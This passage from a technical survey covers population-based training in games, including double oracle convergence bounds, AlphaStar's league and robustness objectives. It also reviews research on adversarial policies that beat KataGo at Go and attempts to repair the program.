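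With k = 20, each player may choose any number from 0 to 1,048,575. The game needs only about a hundred states because the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. After each of the 20 digits, there are only five possibilities to track: the numbers are equal so far, one player is ahead by what may end up being exactly one (two cases), or one player is ahead by more (two cases). The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number.

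If both populations begin with 0, the best response is 1, which earns two points, while any larger number earns only one. Once both populations contain 0 and 1, the equilibrium between them is for both players to choose 1, and the best response to that is 2. The algorithm adds one number at a time, so it needs 1,048,575 steps to reach the highest, which would take about 120 years if each best response took an hour to train. Starting from random numbers helps little, because the larger of two random starting numbers is on average two-thirds of the way up, which leaves about 350,000 steps. The policy also doesn't become less exploitable along the way, because an opponent who knows it can beat it by two points until the algorithm adds the highest number.

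The game fits the spinning-top theorem. Bigger numbers always beat smaller ones, so it has no cycles, and every cluster contains a single policy. A population of one is enough to ensure that each new policy is stronger than the last, but there are more than a million clusters to climb through. Cluster width determines how many opponents an agent must face at once to keep improving, but not how many rounds of improvement lie ahead. Double oracle keeps every policy it finds, so its population grows past a million in this game.

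Zhang and Sandholm prove several versions of the result, which differ in how unfavorably the algorithm must break ties. Ties can arise when several policies are equally good best responses or when the small game has several equilibria. Some versions assume *adversarial* tie-breaking, where the algorithm always makes the choice that delays it most.

| Game | Players see all earlier moves | Starting policies | Ties |
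|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger number | No | Random | None arise |
| Bigger number without the bonus for winning by one | Yes | Random | Adversarial choice of best response |
| Game on an ordinary tree, not zero-sum | No | Worst case | Adversarial choice of equilibrium |
| Zero-sum game on an ordinary tree | Yes | Worst case | Adversarial choice of both |

The second row shows how much ties can matter. Without the bonus, every number above the opponent's is an equally good response. An algorithm that always picks the next number up still takes about a million steps, but one that picks at random among the winning numbers would reach the top in about 14 steps on average. The last row describes the games most like chess or Go, for which the proof assumes the worst case in every respect. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether some of these assumptions can be dropped. They also note that this result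 fails if the algorithm adds a response only when it brings a minimum gain.

Another of their games needs a much smaller population for a good approximation. One player chooses a string of 20 binary digits, and the other wins by guessing it exactly. An exact equilibrium needs all 1,048,576 strings, because the guesser can ignore any string that the first player never uses. But if the first player mixes evenly over just 100 strings, even a guesser who knows all of them wins only 1% of the time. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of strings used, whatever their length.

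### Why practice is faster, and what the samples leave out

Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle and related algorithms usually converge quickly. "Only tens or hundreds of iterations" have been enough for strong play in games far too large to enumerate. Several features of real games and training could explain the gap between hundreds and millions.

In chess and Go, every win counts the same, so a learner has no reason to prefer the narrowest win, and a single round of training may skip many levels of skill. Many projects also start from human games, which puts their first policies high up the spinning top. Some variants of double oracle have better guarantees. Two of them need a number of steps at most polynomial in the size of the game, although this helps little in a game as large as Go.

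The most important reason may be that "strong play" is a weaker standard than equilibrium. A practical project stops when its agent beats the available opponents or when further training finds no improvement. If the best response is only approximate, finding no improvement may only mean that the learner did not search well enough. The lower bounds count the steps until no policy in the whole game can win more than a small amount.

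The measured games have a similar limitation. Their samples consist of search programs, league agents and groups of human players, all of which play against many different opponents. The samples would not include a policy trained to beat one particular program. Such a policy would look weak by average win rate if it lost to everything else, but adding it could still change the shape of the top. Suppose program P beats program Q and both beat the rest of the sample. P is then the entire first cluster, and one policy seems to be enough at the top. Adding an attacker that beats P but loses to Q creates a cycle, so the first cluster may grow from one policy to three. Samples without attackers can therefore make the top look narrower than it is, and developers of strong agents most want to know the width there.

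Nash clustering does not rule out such attackers, because it guarantees only that a cluster's equilibrium mixture does not lose to weaker clusters. Any one member, such as the one program a company releases, can lose badly to a policy from a much weaker cluster.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, trained against a large population of opponents in StarCraft II, a game in which two players collect resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe about 10^26 possible actions at each step. They judged that random exploration would almost never discover a complete new plan, such as building air units and using them well, because this would take a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps.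 They therefore first trained a network to imitate human games, then improved it through reinforcement learning against a *league* of opponents.

The league contained twelve agents in training, which played three roles:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, were the product. They played against themselves and against past members of the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
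- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and searched for weaknesses in them.
- Six league exploiters played against all past members and searched for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league. Exploiters could also return to the original human-imitating network, which encouraged them to find new lines of attack. They served to expose the main agents to damaging strategies they would otherwise not have met, so they did not have to be good all-round players. Training ran for 44 days, with 32 specialised processors for each of the twelve agents, and produced almost 900 players. The main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server.

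Vinyals and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it in a smaller version with one map and one race. They measured strength in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, against a fixed set of test agents. Main agents alone reached 1540, adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On the usual Elo scale, the 284-point difference means that the version with all three types would win about 84% of games against the version with only main agents.

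The population appeared to matter less in other comparisons. Pure self-play reached 1519, only 21 points below a half-and-half mixture of self-play and past opponents, although it retained less of its ability to beat its earlier versions. Training against an even mixture of all past versions scored much lower, at 1143. Human data had by far the largest effect, and without it the agent reached just 149. This fits the idea that a population needs to contribute less when training starts from a strong agent.

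These experiments changed the kinds of opponents in the league and the method for choosing them, but did not compare leagues of different sizes, such as 100 and 900 players of the same kinds. They therefore cannot show how strength grows with league size. A fixed set of test agents also cannot adapt to the agent under test. The matches against people had a similar weakness. Vinyals and colleagues say that anonymous one-off games do not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to an opponent who played it repeatedly.

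During training, the main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust, but the same decline would occur if weaknesses remained and the exploiters were not good enough to find them. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, provides some support for this second explanation. It gave exploiters specific goals and reports that they were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. A few good exploiters may therefore be more useful than many poor ones, and a league that contains only poor ones may look robust even if it is not.

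### Recent population methods

Most current methods are forms of *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. They follow double oracle but use reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response instead of an exact one, and they usually approximate the equilibrium too. Researchers still vary both steps. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for instance, has a large language model write each new policy as a computer program.

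That paper also suggests one reason a large population may bring little benefit. The equilibrium mixture often puts nearly all its weight on the newest counter-policy, so a new best response learns to beat that one opponent and may be brittle against the others. If a population has 100 members and the newest receives 95% of the weight, each of the others appears on average in about one training game in 2,000. AlphaStar's league partly avoided this problem by choosing opponents according to how often they won, whether or not they belonged to the equilibrium.

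Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, study how quickly a growing population settles on a good mixture of policies. An earlier method reset all the weights to be equal whenever it added a policy. Theirs gives each new policy the weight it would have earned had it been available from the start, calculated from the opponent's average past play. If the total penalty for adding policies is at most proportional to their number, the remaining exploitability falls as the square root of k/T, where k is the final population size and T is the number of rounds. A population twice as large therefore needs twice as many rounds to keep the same guarantee. Experiments in small games support the condition on the penalty, and Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that many benchmark games need only a small set of effective policies.

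Their guarantee covers exploitability by policies already in the population. In the bigger-number game, a population containing every number up to 1,000 would soon settle on 1,000, and no member could gain anything against it. An outside opponent who chose 1,001 would win two points every time. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the search for best responses can find such an opponent, and in a large game this search is itself an approximate training run.

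## Shifted distributions compared with opponents who adapt

A trained agent has weaknesses that its training population never exposed, and how much they harm its performance depends on what leads the agent into them. Bad weather or unlikely dice rolls can create an unfamiliar situation, but they occur regardless of the agent's weaknesses. An opponent who wants to win may search for the situation that hurts the agent most.

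### Three objectives

Let L(π, s) be the probability that policy π loses from situation s, and let P be the distribution of situations in training. Ordinary training minimises the average probability of losing, E_{s~P}[L(π, s)].

*Distributionally robust optimization* minimises the worst average loss over a set U of distributions chosen by the designer, max_{Q∈U} E_{s~Q}[L(π, s)]. A simple choice of U is every distribution that makes no situation more than κ times as likely as it was in training. Good performance on this objective is called *distributional robustness*.

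The third objective is the loss against the worst-case opponent, max_σ L(π, σ), where σ ranges over all of the opponent's policies and L(π, σ) is the probability of losing to σ. Exploitability measures this loss relative to equilibrium play. The two are equal in a game that equilibrium play never loses, if losing scores −1 and any other result scores 0. *Strategic robustness* is good performance against opponents who choose their behaviour in response to the agent's policy.

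Suppose policy A plays such a game perfectly except in one position, where it always loses, and this position came up once in a million training games. Policy B loses 1% of its games from every position, whatever its opponent does.

| Objective | Policy A loses | Policy B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average over training situations | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Worst case with κ = 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Worst case with κ = 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
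| Worst opponent, who can steer to the position | 100% | 1% |

Policy A looks far better on average and still looks better when κ is 1,000, but the ranking reverses once κ passes 10,000. Testing on ordinary games would not help much, because 100,000 games drawn from the training distribution have about a 90% chance of missing the bad position.

The second and third objectives both pick the worst case after seeing the policy and differ only in what they allow to vary. An opponent's policy also produces a distribution of situations, but it can greatly change the probabilities of her own choices and can't change those of dice rolls. If reaching the bad position takes six of her own choices, each of which training opponents made one time in ten, she can go there in every game. If three of the six are instead dice rolls with the same odds, she can get there only once in 1,000 games. A single limit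 κ doesn't distinguish between these cases.

*Robust Markov games* apply the idea of a stated set to games with many steps and several players. Each player prepares for the worst transition probabilities in a set that the designer specifies for each state. Small allowances multiply across steps. If each of the six events can become twice as likely, the position can become 64 times as likely, which is still only 64 games in a million.

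### What recorded play must contain

The difference between the objectives also determines what data an agent needs when it learns from a fixed record of games. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) summarises results showing that, for an agent acting alone, the record only needs to cover one optimal policy. The agent can treat poorly recorded actions as bad. This pessimism may make it miss some good alternatives, but it can still match the policy in the record.

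Cui and Du use a one-step game to show that this kind of pessimism fails with an opponent. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one. The data contain any number of plays of three of the four joint choices but none of the fourth, whose payoff may be 0 or 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 or 1 (never recorded) | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is top-left, because the row player would lose by moving to the bottom and the column player would lose by moving to the right. If it is 1, the equilibrium is bottom-right. No method can tell the two games apart from the record, so whatever policies it recommends, the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

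Cui and Du prove that the record must cover all *unilateral deviations*, meaning every situation that can arise when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything, and that this is sufficient. This requirement is much weaker than covering the whole game. In a one-step game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, the record needs only 19 of the 100 joint choices, but a developer who doesn't know the equilibrium doesn't know which 19.

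The same problem arises when a learner copies experts without seeing any payoffs. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a program that learns to recommend routes to drivers by copying an earlier program's recommendations. If every driver obeys, the drivers are as well off as before. But a driver who ignores the advice may lead the traffic into a state missing from the record. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner matches the expert exactly in every recorded state, yet the incentive to disobey grows in proportion to the length of the game.

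Their bound also covers experts who visit every state with probability at least β. If the learner's average copying error on the expert's states is ε, the extra incentive to deviate can be as large as ε·u·H/β, up to a constant, where H is the number of steps and u limits how much a single deviation can reduce the expert's payoff. The factor 1/β appears because the average gives little weight to errors in rare states. Being completely wrong in a state that the expert visits with probability one in a million adds only one in a million to the learner's average error.

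In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) replace β with a less demanding measure, the ratio between how often a deviating player visits a state and how often that state appears in the record. States that no player can reach by deviating alone no longer matter. When the ratio is infinite, there are games in which no method that relies only on the record can get close to equilibrium, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions lead from one state to the next.

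*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows how the number of recorded games depends on this ratio, using a game with only three states. Player 2 moves first and either ends the game with no payoff to anyone or enters a round of matching pennies. One payoff in that round is slightly higher than usual, so player 1 wins a little on average if both play well. In equilibrium, player 2 therefore always ends the game, and the recorded games never include the matching-pennies round. A learner that copies player 1 has to guess how to play it. If it guesses "always heads", player 2 can enter and win a point every time.

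Equilibrium players never enter, because entering would be a mistake against a competent player 1. But such moves become sensible against a player who has not learned to answer them, so the record has to include them.

Suppose the recorded players do enter the second round, with probability ρ. To get within ε of equilibrium there, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² visits, as in the coin-tossing example in the section on lower bounds. Each visit takes 1/ρ games on average, so the record must contain on the order of 1/(ρε²) games. With ρ at one in a million and ε at 0.1, that is 100 million games, ignoring constants. Any method needs at least this many, and the best guarantee for simple copying requires a number of games that grows with the square of 1/ρ.

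The dependence on ρ disappears if the learner can ask the expert what to do in states it chooses. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues propose a method in which one player follows the expert's policy while the other learns to reach each state in turn. The learner records how the expert responds, then repeats the process with the roles swapped. In a race between two agents on a 3×3 grid with 72 states, simple copying remained exploitable regardless of the amount of data, while this method became steadily less exploitable. The resources it needs grow with the cube of the number of states, so it is impractical for large games. It also needs an expert who already knows how to answer bad moves, which developers of a superhuman agent don't have.

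A program that learns by self-play has an advantage over one that learns by copying, because it receives the payoffs and can generate games that the copied data lacks. Its training still has to lead it to the states that matter. One experiment measured how much it matters who chooses the states where something goes wrong.

### Removing actions at random and on purpose

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained agents by self-play and then removed some of their legal actions, such as raising in poker. In one condition the removals were random. In the other, a second network learned which action to remove in which state. Training alternated between 500 more games for the victim (the agent losing actions) and one update to the second network, repeated 20 to 25 times. The main test used Leduc poker with decks of 6 to 40 cards. The table gives the victim's average payoff per hand over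 five runs.

| States in which the victim acts | No removal | Random removal | Targeted removal | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

The ratios compare final losses. Subtracting what the victim lost without any removal gives 2.3 in the smallest game and 5.4 in the largest.

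Each game used the same type of victim for both kinds of removal, but the two did not necessarily affect the same number of states. Kujur matched that number only in the smallest game, with a simpler learner. Removing actions in about 65 states cost the victim 2.32 a hand when an attacker chose the states and 1.03 when they were chosen at random, again a ratio of about 2.2. The paper gives the size of this game as about 50 states, but its diagnostics list 74. The 4.8 figure comes from a comparison without this control, so part of it may be due to the attacker removing actions in more states.

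The ratio also does not rise smoothly with the size of the game. Targeted removal did roughly the same damage at every size, while random removal did about half as much damage at 389 states as at 50, and then levelled off. In a game outside poker, where two agents compete to collect resources on a grid with 18,604 states, the ratio was only 1.4, and both kinds of removal did little harm. Kujur attributes this to many states in that game mattering about equally, which leaves an attacker little to target. This suggests that targeting has a larger advantage when a few decisions are crucial, which is not necessarily the case in a large game.

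The experiment is weaker evidence about coverage. The victim kept training after the removals and did not recover, but even a perfect player may earn less with fewer options. Without the equilibrium value of the reduced game, we cannot tell how much of the loss better training could have prevented. In the smallest game, the simpler learner lost 0.58 a hand when the removals applied only during testing and 2.65 when it continued training under them. The larger loss probably occurred because its self-play opponent was learning to exploit the missing options.

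Kujur also tried preparing victims with random removals. One version reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 a hand, but with another the loss was 2.64, and all three figures have wide margins of error. The networks and games were small, and the attacker, unlike ordinary co-players, controlled the environment. Still, random variety helped at most modestly against removals that an attacker had chosen.

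### Opponents who respond over time

In repeated play, an opponent can also change her policy in response to the agent's actions, and the ordinary measure of regret doesn't count the payoff the agent loses by provoking her. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 5. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move.

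An agent that never cooperates earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the next 99, or 104 in total. Its ordinary regret is zero, because cooperating in every round against the opponent's actual moves would have earned only 3. But the opponent defected after the first round because the agent had refused to cooperate. If the agent had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 300.

*Policy regret* counts this difference of 196. If μ_t is the agent's policy in round t and f_t is the rule by which the opponent chooses her policy from the agent's policies so far, the policy regret after T rounds is

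max_μ Σ_t [V(μ, f_t(μ, …, μ)) − V(μ_t, f_t(μ_1, …, μ_t))],

where V is the agent's expected payoff. Ordinary regret keeps the opponent's actual policy, f_t(μ_1, …, μ_t), in both terms. Training against frozen opponents cannot teach an agent about the missing cost, because a frozen opponent does the same thing whatever the agent did earlier.

Even low ordinary regret, which compares a learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, can be out of reach. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that in two-player Markov games with H steps, a learner that sees only the opponent's actions can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of games played until that number reaches roughly 2^H. For a game of 30 steps, that is about a billion games. This can happen in a game with only a handful of states and against an opponent whose policy never changes,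 if that policy depends on the history of the game.

An opponent with a memory can act like a combination lock. For example, she might give the learner a good result only if its 30 moves, each a choice between two options, match a secret sequence. The board could go through the same states every time, so the learner could visit all of them repeatedly without learning what the opponent remembers.

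The number of games needed becomes manageable if the opponent reveals her full policy after each game. Liu and colleagues' algorithm then has regret on the order of √(H⁴S²AK) against the best policy that looks only at the current state, where H is the number of steps per game, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of games. With ten steps, ten states and four joint actions, the average regret falls below one point out of a possible ten after about 4 million games, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the comparison includes policies that also use the history, the exponential bound returns unless the opponent chooses from a small set of policies. Even then, the computation can be infeasible when the learner knows the rules and the opponent's few policies.

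*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies policy regret against an opponent that remembers a limited number of the learner's past policies and responds to them consistently. It gives one algorithm for opponents that remember a single policy and another for opponents with longer memories. In both cases, policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee for longer memories depends on the smallest positive probability of visiting any state, and the paper conjectures that this dependence is unavoidable. Rarely visited states are therefore a likely obstacle even for an agent that can learn about its opponent during play. Low policy regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since an opponent can use an agent's willingness to adapt to extort it.

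### When a limited set of opponents is enough

Requiring good play against every possible policy can be excessive. The worst opponent in the third objective knows the agent's policy exactly and has unlimited computing power to find the best response. Real opponents have limited computing power, limited access to the agent and limited attempts. A designer could reasonably ask for good performance only against opponents within these limits. This is a distributionally robust objective, with the set of distributions chosen to describe those opponents.

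A limit on the number of games an opponent can play corresponds to a value of κ. An opponent who does not know where policy A's bad position lies, and who plays like the training opponents, finds it with probability at most N in a million over N games. Over 100 games, her chance is at most one in 10,000, the same as the worst case for a single game with κ = 100. Policy A would be a sensible choice for a tournament against such players.

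An attacker also does less damage when it has less information. When Kujur's attacker could see only the public card and the betting, not the victim's own card, its removals cost the simpler learner 1.71 a hand instead of 2.30. Random removals cost 0.98. Liu and colleagues' result for small sets of policies shows that limiting the opponents also makes it easier to learn from them.

Aiming for the worst case can also mean failing to exploit a predictable opponent. Liu and colleagues describe a rock-paper-scissors player who shows rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. The equilibrium policy only breaks even against this player on average, while a learner that noticed the pattern could win almost every round.

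The argument for a limited set is weakest when an opponent can search in private. Someone with a copy of the program can play a million games against it before entering the tournament, so the limit of 100 attempts no longer restricts her search. Once she finds a line that beats the program, she can repeat it or share it with others. She may not need a copy of the program. In Kuhn poker, where the victim has only six states, Kujur found that removals learned against one victim did at least as much damage to others trained separately.

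A designer who uses a limited set therefore has to predict what opponents will be able to find. The designer can start by training the agent against known attacks as often as they like, but a new attacker can then search for weaknesses in the trained agent. In Go, researchers have compared the two cases by testing repaired programs against the old attackers and against newly trained ones.

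## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to repair them

The best evidence about opponents who can search for weaknesses in private comes from Go, because anyone can download a superhuman Go program and play against it without limit. An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make one particular agent lose. Adam Gleave and colleagues developed the idea in 2020 using simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player contest through self-play. The humanoids performed below human level, so their failures might have reflected a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

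### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

KataGo learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move it plays much better than any human.

The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from its own moves. It can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the weights. It predicts its opponent's replies with the victim's network, rather than with its own as in self-play, so its search favours moves that this victim will answer badly. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong program and learn little, so it first plays early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version or to one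 that searches more.

As in Timbers and colleagues' tests, the attacker's win rate gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The scoring usually includes a half-point that prevents draws, so equilibrium play wins half its games if the players' colours are random. A victim that loses 97% of its games therefore falls at least 47 percentage points short of equilibrium play, where the maximum possible shortfall is 50.

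In the earliest attack on KataGo, the attacker trained for about 20 GPU-days (days of work for one V100, a data-centre graphics chip), or 0.13% of KataGo's own training, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules on which KataGo trained, an area does not count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even stones that cannot survive. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's largest area, KataGo passed before removing them, and the attacker passed in reply and won on points.

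Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its permanently safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. However, the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whichever side moves first loses its stones, so both players should pass. Another attacker learned to steer the patched program into these standoffs, although it lost to the unpatched version.

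### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program for 2,223 GPU-days, an estimated 10% to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker won with what they call the *cyclic attack*.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group with two separate holes inside it is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join into a closed ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points next to it and cannot be defended. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the attacker fills the last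 empty point and removes the entire ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search therefore helps KataGo, but no practical amount makes it safe. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games at 800 visits.

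The attacker is a poor Go player whose network has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs easily beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues' samples could not show this kind of cycle because they contained no attackers. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and analysed with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

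The same attacker, with no further training, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player of its strength would normally win none. People have transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which is not publicly available. An attacker can therefore search an open program privately for a weakness and use it against a closed one.

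### Adding positions from known attacks

The cyclic weakness should be a good candidate for repair, because people can describe it and novices quickly learn to defend against it. Go is also a zero-sum game with simple rules, and KataGo already plays far better than any human. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs: adding positions from known attacks to KataGo's training, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network.

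KataGo's developer, David Wu, had begun the first of these in December 2022. He made 0.08% of self-play games start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. As Go players found other versions of the attack, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. He had used the same method before to correct how KataGo played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening.

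By a rough estimate, KataGo played 14,000 to 50,000 games that started from an attack during the first year of this training. Tseng and colleagues' figures imply that it gained about 870 million training samples that year. Its training log lists 4.7 billion samples from 95 million games, or about 50 per game, so it played some 17 million games in the year. The estimate assumes that 0.08% to 0.3% of those started from an attack. Random perturbation would take far longer to produce that many rings on the point of capture.

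By May 2023, the original attacker rarely beat KataGo. Against a network from that month, it won none of 50 games at 32 visits and 6% of games when KataGo did not search. The table shows how attackers trained against the repaired networks performed. The compute column gives each attacker's total training compute as a share of the victim's, including the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

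| KataGo network | Attacker | Compute | Victim's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 10% | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
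| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also report that retraining raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, but they do not give the victim's search level for that figure. The omission matters because every attack in the table that they tested at two search levels did worse when the victim searched more.

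In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0% at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new KataGo. The resulting larger-ring attacker won most of its games even at 65,536 visits, though the newer KataGo networks need only about 64 visits to play better than any human.

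The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not involve a ring. The victim needlessly offers two stones, and the attacker captures them. The victim then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids that move. As a result, a group of the attacker's that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, although the gift attacker could not beat them.

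The gift attack quickly becomes less effective above 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues explain that the damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the victim's mistake, so a slightly deeper search will find it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the attacker can keep increasing that number so that even a much deeper search misses the danger.

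Pelrine also tried the attacks himself against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack when KataGo did not search, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the retrained cyclic attack at 512 visits. The attack with the larger ring was much easier to imitate, and he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

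Seeded positions come only from attacks that somebody has already found. *Iterated adversarial training* automates the search for new attacks by training attacker and victim in turn. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, starting with the KataGo network of June 2022 and its original cyclic attacker.

In each round, the victim played 82% of its training games against itself, to preserve its general skill, and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker. When its win rate against that attacker stopped rising, the researchers froze the victim and trained the attacker against it. They stopped when the attacker won often enough or had used up its budget. Across the nine rounds, defence took 282 GPU-days and attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

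Each victim soon beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though few reached 100%, even against such a weak player. The victims also beat all the earlier attackers, partly because the training data still included games from every previous round. The final victim was only slightly weaker than the network it started from, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

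But no victim had trained against the ninth attacker, and it won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the victim, where the victim's total includes the compute for all the attackers used to prepare it. The unmodified KataGo network had a higher win rate against the final victim, 66% at 4,096 visits, but it is one of the strongest Go players in the world. The attacker won because the victim made mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

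The ninth attacker descended from the previous eight, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the series. One started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. It never played against the intermediate victims, and its total compute was 5% of the final victim's. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both learned new versions of the cyclic attack.

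These results suggest that the nine rounds gave partial protection. New attackers using little compute beat the victim at a search level that is already superhuman, but failed once it searched eight times as much. It is hard to say whether longer training would have overcome that. Progress had levelled off in both runs, but the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began beating KataGo at high search levels. The ninth attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so a serious weakness remained at that level, even though the attackers outside the series did not find it.

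The experiment is also a limited test of the method, because it ran for only nine rounds with mostly modest attacks and cannot show what a hundred rounds of strong attacks would do. Three of the middle attackers, in rounds five, six and eight, performed poorly against their own victims, partly because the researchers lacked the resources to train them for longer. The next victims may have learned little from playing against them.

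The rounds do show how narrowly the victim generalized from each attack. Every attacker won with a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. The second attacker put a very large group inside the ring, the fourth to sixth used small ones, and the ninth used a small diamond. A person who knew how to beat one of these attackers would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but each variant could be a new problem for the victim. In the terms used earlier, the previous rings were not close equivalents of the next one for the victim.

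The repaired programs also shared a weakness that their training had not removed. Without any further training, the ninth attacker won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo network, which had been trained on seeded positions with a different collection of rings.

### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used a *convolutional* neural network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Information from one side of a large ring has to pass through many layers to reach the other side. In a *transformer*, each part of the board can draw on every other part in a single layer. If the convolutional design caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

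Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches, from scratch using self-play over 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the strongest humans with 32,768 visits and slightly better with 65,536. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on a public Go server. It lost the third game after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo once had the same problem, which was corrected by training it on extra positions that the transformer did not receive.

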